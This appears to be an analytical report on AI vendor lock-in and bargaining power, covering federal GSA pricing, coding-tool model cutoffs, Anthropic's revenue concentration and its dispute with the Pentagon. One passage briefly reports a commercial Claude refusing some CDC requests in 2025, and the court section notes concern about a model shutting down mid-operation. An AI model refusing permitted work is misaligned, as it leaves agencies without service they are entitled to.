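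Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says that federal civilian agencies used Claude about 20 times as much as a year earlier. At list price, that would cost 20 times as much, or 12 times with the 40% discount. Agencies may be getting good value for this. In a four-week pilot in Utah's state government, 71% of the 34 developers who received Anthropic's coding tool reported saving at least 20 hours, although this figure comes from the seller.

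### How far the prediction came true

Tillipman was right that the nominal prices for ChatGPT and Claude would not last. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, had expected the same in December 2025. But almost any sustainable price is higher than a dollar, so the increase is weak evidence that the providers exploited dependent agencies.

The new terms are better than a captive customer would normally get. Agencies can stop using ChatGPT or Claude without owing a minimum payment. Bot Mutiny also found that GSA's summary of the OpenAI agreement includes most-favoured pricing protection, which typically entitles a buyer to terms at least as good as those of comparable customers. OpenAI offers the same 50% discount to state governments, which were not eligible for the one-dollar offer. If OpenAI were charging federal agencies extra because they had grown used to ChatGPT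 over the year, the agencies should be paying more than these newer customers.

A uniform price doesn't completely rule out lock-in. OpenAI may have set a higher price for everyone than it would have if federal agencies could leave more easily. But it has good reason to keep the price attractive, because most state and local employees don't have ChatGPT yet, and federal agencies can still get Gemini, Grok and Perplexity for almost nothing.

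The government also negotiated as a group, which is one of Emerson's four ways to reduce dependence. A single agency whose staff rely on ChatGPT has little leverage over OpenAI, whereas GSA can affect sales across the government. GSA says OneGov doesn't create lock-in, because agencies remain free to choose their products and must still follow the usual competition rules. This addresses contractual lock-in but not Tillipman's worry about habits, which can develop even when an agency is legally free to leave.

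Google's extension makes it possible to test how strong those habits are. Until the end of February 2027, an agency can pay for ChatGPT by the token or use Gemini for 47 cents. If agencies that used ChatGPT during the promotion keep paying for it, they either think it is better or find switching too much trouble. Comparing them with agencies that used neither product could help show which explanation is right. If the agencies new to both mostly choose Gemini while similar agencies that used ChatGPT for a year keep it, habit is probably the cause.

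The prediction will face a harder test when the ChatGPT and Claude agreements end, within about a month of each other, at the turn of 2029. By then, agencies will have had more than three years to build these products into their work. The close timing could help GSA, because it can ask each provider to bid for the other's customers, but only if agencies are able to switch. Comparing models has also become more expensive for agencies. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA now charges a platform fee plus usage costs for USAi, its own platform for evaluating models.

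### Private companies and their AI bills

Many private companies made the same change earlier, from paying a fixed fee for each employee, or *seat*, to paying for what they use. Analysts quoted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) say that this makes costs hard to predict. The research firm Gartner blames providers for not explaining clearly how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill.

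By June 2026, companies were complaining openly about the cost of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. The article also repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That sum is hard to believe, because it would have been about an eighth of Anthropic's monthly revenue at the time.

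Some of the complaints were about value. Bain, a consultancy with an interest in selling advice on AI, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, and 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios. Such companies may have a strong bargaining position because they would lose little by using less AI.

Companies responded by limiting use, choosing older and cheaper models, and adopting open models, according to PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Limiting use or choosing an older model can reduce the bill without making a company less dependent on its provider. Moving work to another developer's model is better evidence that a company can leave its provider.

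PYMNTS reports some movement of this kind, saying that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in tokens used on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. But OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so their behavior is a poor guide to what a bank would do after spending a year building software around Claude. Federal agencies have fewer alternatives than either, because GSA requires cloud suppliers to have passed a government security review or be undergoing one.

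The most dramatic survey result comes from Cloudera, which sells data and AI software. *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'* (Kelly, 2026) reports Cloudera's finding that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. The figure combines companies that cut their use of AI with those that only changed how they used it, so it doesn't show that 89% are buying less.

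Customers also became tougher at renewal. In *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, Palazzolo reports hearing many accounts of large companies renegotiating annual contracts with AI developers. Software sellers traditionally use renewals to persuade customers to commit to spending more, but some of these customers were resisting. These accounts are anecdotal, but they are the opposite of what we would expect if most companies had to accept their provider's terms.

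In June, Anthropic was nevertheless on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue, according to Axios. Customers can complain about the total bill and still find each additional task worth paying for, though some may have kept paying because switching providers would cost too much.

### Three reasons for a higher bill

A bill can rise after a promotion because the subsidy has ended, because the customer uses the service more, or because the provider is taking advantage of lock-in. The following example shows how to tell these causes apart.

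Suppose an agency pays $1 in total for a promotional year and uses AI for 1 million tasks, each of which costs the provider 50 cents. The next year, it uses AI for 3 million tasks at 80 cents each and pays $2.4 million. A comparable agency with no existing provider could buy the same service for 70 cents per task.

| Reason for the increase | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| End of the subsidy | 1 million tasks × $0.50 | $0.5 million |
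| More use | 2 million extra tasks × $0.50 | $1.0 million |
| Ordinary profit | 3 million tasks × $0.20 | $0.6 million |
| Lock-in | 3 million tasks × $0.10 | $0.3 million |

Lock-in accounts for only an eighth of this increase, or 10 cents. That is the only part the agency could have avoided by staying as free to choose as a new customer. A newspaper could still truthfully report that the agency's bill had risen from $1 to $2.4 million.

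The calculation requires the price offered to new customers, the provider's costs and the number of tasks. The price is the easiest to find. GSA could ask every provider to quote for the same work twice, once for an agency that already uses its product and once for an agency that doesn't. Private companies could compare their renewal offers with the introductory offers made to similar firms.

Providers keep their costs largely secret, but the price of running an open-weight model of similar ability gives a rough guide. Several companies can host the same model, so competition should keep that price fairly close to cost. Comparing it with current token prices would also help show whether those prices are subsidised. If they are, prices may rise again even without lock-in. If computing gets cheaper, a provider with captive customers can increase its profit by leaving its price unchanged, so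 a steady price does not rule out lock-in.

The number of tasks is a better measure of use than the number of tokens. A new model may use twice as many tokens to answer the same question, which would double a bill based on tokens. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has to give GSA data on use and savings, with a review after one year. GSA could use that review to ask for tokens per completed task, broken down by model and kind of work.

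Some additional use may come from lock-in, if employees have forgotten how to do a task or the agency has stopped using the old software. An agency can test this by charging each department for the tokens it uses. If departments quickly drop many uses, those uses were convenient only while they were free. If they keep paying, managers still need to find out whether the work is worth the money or nobody can now do it another way.

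## Coding tools and the companies that supply their models

Many software companies buy access to an AI model, build a product around it and sell that product to others, unlike a federal agency that buys ChatGPT for its own work. Their customers depend on a contract between the software company and the model provider, which they usually cannot read. The provider can end that contract. Anthropic cut off most of its supply to Windsurf, an AI coding tool, in 2025, and OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, another such tool, in 2026.

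A programmer using either tool describes a change in ordinary words. The tool finds the relevant files, sends them to a model, applies the model's answer and runs tests. Programmers call the software around the model a *harness*. The toolmaker owns the harness but usually relies on another company's model.

### Cursor and Anthropic in 2025

In early 2025, many programmers considered Claude the best model for coding, and Cursor was one of the most popular ways to use it. Cursor's subscribers asked for Claude, and Anthropic reached many programmers through Cursor, so the two companies needed each other.

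Press reports that year, based on outsiders' estimates, named Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot as Anthropic's two largest customers, together supplying roughly a quarter of its revenue. The closest thing to an original source is Anthropic's prospectus, which lists two unnamed customers that each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025. Their combined 24% fits the estimates but doesn't prove that Cursor was one of the two.

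If it was, Cursor paid Anthropic about $550 million that year. Cursor announced that its sales had reached an annual rate of $500 million in June and $1 billion in November, so that bill would have taken most of what its customers paid. In Emerson's terms, each company had a lot of power over the other, because Anthropic could have removed Cursor's main attraction and Cursor could have moved an eighth of Anthropic's revenue to a rival.

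### When the supplier sells a competing product

Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* (2026). The launch meant that Cursor was buying its most important component, the AI model, from a competitor.

A model supplier that also sells its own coding tool can undercut its customers. Suppose a programmer's monthly use costs Anthropic $60 in computing, and Anthropic charges Cursor $100 for it. Cursor has to charge more than $100 to make a profit. Anthropic can sell the same use through Claude Code for $80 and still earn $20. Cursor can't match that price without losing money, however efficient it is.

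But Anthropic would earn $40 from the same programmer if he stayed with Cursor, so undercutting Cursor halves its immediate profit. Undercutting makes financial sense only if the programmer would otherwise have chosen another company's model, or if a direct customer is worth more in later years. The second condition is plausible because a programmer who uses Cursor can switch models from a menu, whereas one who uses Claude Code has to learn a different tool to switch.

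Model suppliers also compete with their customers outside programming. Spellbook, which sells AI for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Spellbook could switch because another provider's model could do the work, but it still faces the same risk because OpenAI could start offering contract review too.

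### Windsurf loses Claude

In spring 2025, news organisations reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said the company had received less than five days' notice and had wanted to keep paying for all the capacity it used.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay. The shortage meant Anthropic lost little by the decision, since other customers could use the capacity Windsurf gave up.

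Windsurf bought some access to Claude from other companies that host it, but not enough. It stopped offering Claude to users on its free plan, cut the price of using Google's Gemini, and let programmers connect their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf had released its first coding models a few weeks earlier, but they did not make up for losing the model its users wanted.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July, Google hired Mohan and several colleagues and paid to license Windsurf's technology, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, bought the rest of the company. Cognition announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. Windsurf had lost its most popular supplier for over a month because of the planned sale to OpenAI.

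### OpenAI gives notice to Cursor

SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it had but would not receive new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

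OpenAI could do this because its contract had a *change-of-control clause*, which lets one party end a contract if someone takes over the other. Companies want such clauses because they choose a partner partly for who owns it. Without one, OpenAI might have had to supply a rival's subsidiary until the contract ran out. OpenAI had a limited time after the sale to cancel, and it said it chose the latest date it could. That date, 12 November, was 90 days after the sale closed, so the limit was probably 90 days.

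A clause like this forces the supplier to decide early. If OpenAI had waited a year to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost the right to leave on these grounds. The clause also lowers the customer's value before any sale, because a buyer will pay less for a company whose suppliers may leave when it is sold.

OpenAI explained that it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) connects this to *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Cursor handles many answers to difficult programming tasks, and those answers would be valuable for training Grok. Nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's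 models.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and IDC expected Codex to gain from the removal of a leading alternative. Either motive would have led to the same announcement. But programmers could still use OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, which would make misuse easier to trace. This favours the explanation OpenAI gave, because if it had mainly wanted to push people towards Codex, it would have had a reason to close that route too.

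*Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reported that SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" at the end of November and said the tool would continue to support other companies' models. On 3 December, three weeks after the proposed cutoff date, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had made a new deal with SpaceX to keep its models in the tool.

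Both sides had reasons to settle. Ehsan (2026) notes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that programmers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, and SpaceX had just renamed it after one of those models. OpenAI had said in August that it normally relies on custom contracts to make large partners follow its terms, so a new contract gave it a chance to add the protections it wanted. OpenAI's notice ended up serving as a negotiating move, whether or not OpenAI intended it as one.

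| | Windsurf | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What prompted it | Reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf | SpaceX's completed purchase of Cursor |
| Notice | Less than 5 days | 76 days |
| Later outcome | Full access again in July 2025, under a different owner | New deal in December 2026 |

The longer notice was valuable in itself, because in 76 days a company can run its usual work through a second model, find out what goes wrong and fix most of it. In five days, it can do little more than tell its customers.

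### Why Cursor had less to lose

Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. If one in five of those users had left because of the cutoff, Cursor would have lost about 1% of its traffic. At that rate, a tool that relied on OpenAI for 60% of its traffic would have lost 12%, and probably more, since its users would have had fewer good models to move to.

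Truell had an interest in making the loss look small, and his figure covers the summer of 2026, before Astra came out. Programmers might have sent OpenAI's newer models much more than 5% of their work. Some companies may also insist on a tool that offers OpenAI's models even if few of their employees use them.

Cursor could still fall back on Anthropic, Google and Grok, and on its own model, Composer 2.5. Sacra reports that Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot cannot switch off Cursor's copy, so Composer was the only part of Cursor's model supply that a change of ownership could not easily interrupt.

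We cannot tell from the 5% how Cursor would have coped without Anthropic. IDC expected OpenAI's departure to make Cursor more dependent on Claude. A company with five suppliers can be in serious trouble if the largest one leaves, so the share of work that goes to the largest supplier measures a company's safety better than the number of suppliers does.

Anthropic kept supplying Cursor even though a competitor, SpaceX, now owned it, a situation in which it had refused to supply Windsurf. IDC suggests that Anthropic wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computers. This is an inference, but the size of the deal between the two companies makes it plausible. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX to reach $3.1 billion a month, and that either side can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. At that rate Anthropic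 would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as the $9.9 billion it spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Cursor may therefore have kept its access to Claude more because of SpaceX's bargaining power than its own.

### What the protection cost

Using several models adds to a company's expenses every year. Models differ in which instructions they follow well and which mistakes they make, so engineers have to adjust and test the product for each one, and repeat the work when a provider releases a new version. A company that divides its spending among providers may also miss the discounts each offers to large customers.

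These costs aren't much lower for smaller businesses. Suppose it takes $3 million a year to keep a product working well with one more provider's models. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion and 30% for one with sales of $10 million. A small company can reach many models through a single intermediary such as OpenRouter, but it still has to test its product with them.

Training a competitive model costs far more. Cursor began working with SpaceX's AI unit in April 2026 to speed up its training. When its sale to SpaceX closed, Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX would give it the computing power to build stronger and cheaper models. Cursor gave up its independence to secure a supply of models, and the sale then gave OpenAI the right to stop supplying it. Few small companies have anything a buyer would value at $60 billion, and they might lose their other suppliers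 by selling to an AI developer, as nearly happened to Windsurf.

Using several suppliers protects a company if one of them changes its policy or a government orders one to withdraw a model, but not if they all have the same reason to stop supplying it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all sell their own coding tools. If they all decided to keep their best models for their own products, an independent toolmaker would have to rely on open-weight models, even if it had contracts with all four.

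An institution that buys a coding tool can protect itself more easily than the toolmaker can. A bank with its own OpenAI account could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor, though IDC points out that it would have lost Cursor's combined billing and help with choosing models. The bank would also have had a direct contract with OpenAI, in which it could negotiate its own notice period.

### How much Anthropic depends on its customers

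Anthropic filed the first version of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. A week later it filed an amendment that added third-quarter results (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The figures show that Anthropic depends much less on any one customer than it did in 2025.

No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and Fried puts the five largest together at about 25%. Revenue growth alone could explain the change. The $550 million that made up 12% of revenue in 2025 would have been only 1.7% of the $33.2 billion Anthropic took in during those nine months, and a customer could have spent six times that amount and still stayed below 10%.

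Sacra also reports that customers outside the top five accounted for 79% of revenue in the third quarter. If the top five were the same companies in both figures, we can work out their share for the first half of the year.

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | From the five largest customers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $16.3 billion | about $4.7 billion | about 29% |
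| July to September | $17.0 billion | about $3.6 billion | 21% |
| All nine months | $33.2 billion | about $8.3 billion | about 25% |

The five largest customers spent about 50% more per month in those three months than in the previous six. Their share of total spending still fell because other customers' spending grew faster. A customer can therefore lose bargaining power over a growing provider even while buying more from it.

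According to Fried, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hospital that buys Claude through Amazon counts as Anthropic's customer, but Amazon controls the marketplace, so counting customers overstates Anthropic's independence.

Anthropic reports *net revenue retention* of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were now paying, on average, nine times as much. PitchBook's estimate of 40% annual growth per customer was far too low. The average includes customers who left, so it would also be 900% if half had left and the rest were paying eighteen times as much.

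According to Sacra, Anthropic has $13.8 billion in signed contracts that it has yet to fulfil, which is less than one quarter's revenue. Its own spending commitments are about 65 times as large, at $895.4 billion. Nearly all of that is for computing and infrastructure, under agreements that run as late as 2045. The total includes leases that have not yet started and is higher than the figures reported in October.

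Anthropic is in no immediate danger of missing its payments. It owes about $70 billion within twelve months, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026), and four quarters of revenue like the third quarter's would total $68 billion. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The danger Kahn described, of slowing demand while costs stay fixed, is further off.

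If Anthropic lost a customer that supplied 10% of its revenue and could not reduce any of its costs, it would lose about two-thirds of its profit, based on its third-quarter results. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable donations, was 15% that quarter, down from 19% in the second, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is a profit of about $2.5 billion, and 10% of revenue was $1.7 billion.

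In the third quarter, though, Anthropic could have reduced its costs if a large customer had left, because it could have rented less computing power at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on this short-notice capacity, which cost considerably more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic plans to replace it with long-term capacity, which should lower its costs per task. But it will then save less when a customer leaves, so each large customer will have more bargaining power than in 2026.

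Customers as a group already get some concessions. Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. Anthropic may also have been sharing savings with customers as its models became cheaper to run.

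Anthropic also loses revenue when it enforces its terms. According to Fried, 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, and some outside experts think much of it came from distillation. A provider short of revenue would find it harder to turn such customers away, as OpenAI was prepared to do with Cursor.

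Most buyers each supply a very small share of Anthropic's revenue. About 250 customers pay it $10 million or more a year. A customer that pays exactly $10 million supplies about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing it would barely affect Anthropic.

Half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. A company can still depend heavily on a provider that takes up little of its budget, as a hospital depends on its electricity supplier. A small bill also gives managers little reason to negotiate over price or prepare an alternative, so a company can become dependent before its finance department looks closely at the contract.

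## The Pentagon and Claude

The US military was also a small customer by revenue. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That was at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and less than 0.2% at the rate Anthropic was earning by autumn 2026. Losing a company that paid so little would have done Anthropic little harm, but the Pentagon belongs to a government that can punish a supplier as well as stop buying from it. In early 2026 the government did both, even though Claude was then the only model of its kind on the military's classified networks.

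### How Claude reached the classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judgment in one of the lawsuits that followed. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. One partner was the defence software company Palantir. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence.

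Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, who said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude summarised large amounts of information and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* cites two unnamed sources who said the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran, though it was unclear how.

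Slow security approval helps explain why Claude had no competition on these networks. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. The Pentagon could not use a rival's model on them, even a better one, until officials had approved that rival too.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later called this reliance on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, he pointed out that the only approved model might have been one that had fallen behind.

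### Who decides how the military may use AI

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Both bans had always been in its terms for the military.

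Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. It considered Claude too unreliable to control weapons alone, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that Congress had written the existing laws before AI expanded what the government could do. For example, officials may be entitled to hold many separate records about a person, but few people expected that AI would let officials combine such records into a profile of every American.

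The Pentagon replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and its own policies already restricted autonomous weapons. It also objected to any supplier restricting lawful use of what it called a "critical capability". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Few commanders would want to depend on reaching a company by phone during an attack. Thayer (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may refuse the government's business, but thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier of essential technology keeps control over lawful uses.

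The Pentagon had some reason to worry about refusals. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody accused the company of bad faith.

If both uses were already forbidden, the exceptions should have added little immediate restriction, but they would have made the limits on autonomous weapons harder to change. Those limits were the Pentagon's own policy, which it could change by itself, whereas changing a contract would also have required Anthropic's consent. The Pentagon offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but Anthropic said the wording would still let the military disregard the limits.

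I think the disagreement is hard to settle because each side was right about the other's weakness. Anthropic's executives are not accountable to voters, and the Pentagon knows less than Anthropic about how Claude fails. The exceptions were also weaker in practice than they seemed in the argument. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so it had to trust the military to follow them.

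### From ultimatum to removal

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California judgment, later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger, while the second implied it was essential to national security. Both threats nevertheless put pressure on Anthropic to accept the terms.

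Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the military up to six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during that time. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had sought similar protections on surveillance and autonomous weapons but later had to amend the agreement. So the Pentagon was apparently willing to accept some written limits from a supplier.

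Anthropic received formal notice of its designation on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft contract and told him they were "very close". A Pentagon memorandum then gave the military 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

Experts disagreed more about which part of removing Claude would be slow than about how long it would take. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. But the Pentagon also had to approve the new model, remove Claude from each system separately and retrain staff. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. She also worried that staff who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would keep looking for those and miss the new model's.

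By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 26 August, BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products. Two weeks later, Michael still put the figure at about 90%. He said that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

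The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The removal took about seven months and finished roughly a month late. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) noted nobody had explained the delay, though 정 attributes it to Claude's presence in several systems. VMware's customers had a similar experience, moving the easy systems first and struggling with the rest.

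We don't know how much performance the military lost. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. Neither man is a neutral judge, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael led the negotiations against Anthropic.

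### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotaging or subverting a system | Any person manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
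| Decision | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, the government had first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin found no good evidence for this fear and concluded that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government.

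She also struck down Hegseth's order to military contractors and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. The final order permanently blocks the punitive measures but leaves the Pentagon still free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation, so the Pentagon could keep enforcing it all summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the military needs new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic's shaping of each version's behavior through training could count as manipulation under the 2018 law, even if Anthropic meant well. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also gave weight to the danger of a model shutting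 down unexpectedly and causing an operation to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law uses "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she read it to mean deliberate subversion and deceit, a meaning that would not cover a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being officially labeled a security threat.

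The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts differed on the government's motives. Lin thought the government was retaliating against speech, while the majority thought the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Both could be right, because a government can have a legitimate reason to drop a supplier and an illegitimate reason to punish it further.

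Together, the rulings keep Claude out of military systems, including those that contractors build or run. Contractors may still use Claude for unrelated work, and civilian agencies may buy it, as many do under GSA's discount.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed pro-government rulings. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again. The case matters more for whether the Pentagon can threaten its next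 supplier in the same way.

### How a dependent buyer can be the stronger party

In the earlier bargaining example, a hospital that had lost its alternatives kept 4.5 of the value of its AI service, while a hospital with good alternatives kept 7. Both could threaten only to leave. Now suppose the first hospital could also impose a loss of 6 on the provider whenever they failed to agree. The provider's outside option would fall from 0 to −6:

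surplus = 10 − 2 − 1 − (−6) = 13.

The hospital would get 7.5, its outside option of 1 plus half the surplus, and the price would fall from 5.5 to 2.5. By making the provider's alternative worse than its own, it would do better than the hospital with good alternatives, even though it would still be in serious trouble without the service.

Cancelling the Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic would have cost the company at most $100 million a year, plus whatever the military was spending through partners such as Palantir. But Anthropic told a California court that the full set of measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly maximum under the agreement.

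Hegseth's order to contractors could have done far more damage, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military and also supply much of Anthropic's computing power and bring in much of its revenue. If they had followed the order literally, Anthropic might not have survived. Microsoft's lawyers instead concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Lin suspended the order on 26 March, which removed much of the government's leverage.

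Anthropic had little opportunity to exploit the military's dependence in the meantime. It could withhold new versions of Claude, but it couldn't switch off the copies already on military networks. It had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so it was not threatening a sudden withdrawal. A provider that ran the service on its own computers would have gained more power from the long replacement time.

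Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had other customers. A supplier that earned most of its revenue from the military could hardly have done so. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after Trump's order, many of them in support of Anthropic's position. But more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic still grew quickly, and its share sale in November went ahead.

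The Pentagon never got Anthropic to accept its terms, so its power, in Emerson's sense, was not great enough to overcome Anthropic's resistance. The bargaining example leaves out this possibility because it reduces everything to price. Amodei saw the two exceptions as part of Anthropic's purpose, and he may also have expected the courts to limit the punishment. The Pentagon was stronger in a narrower sense, because it could end the relationship, withstand the loss and impose further losses on Anthropic.

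Carrying out the threat was expensive for the Pentagon, which had to replace a model that Hegseth himself had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". An ordinary buyer would gain little from punishing a supplier it had already decided to leave, but a government that expects to negotiate with many AI providers might gain more, because punishing one warns the others.

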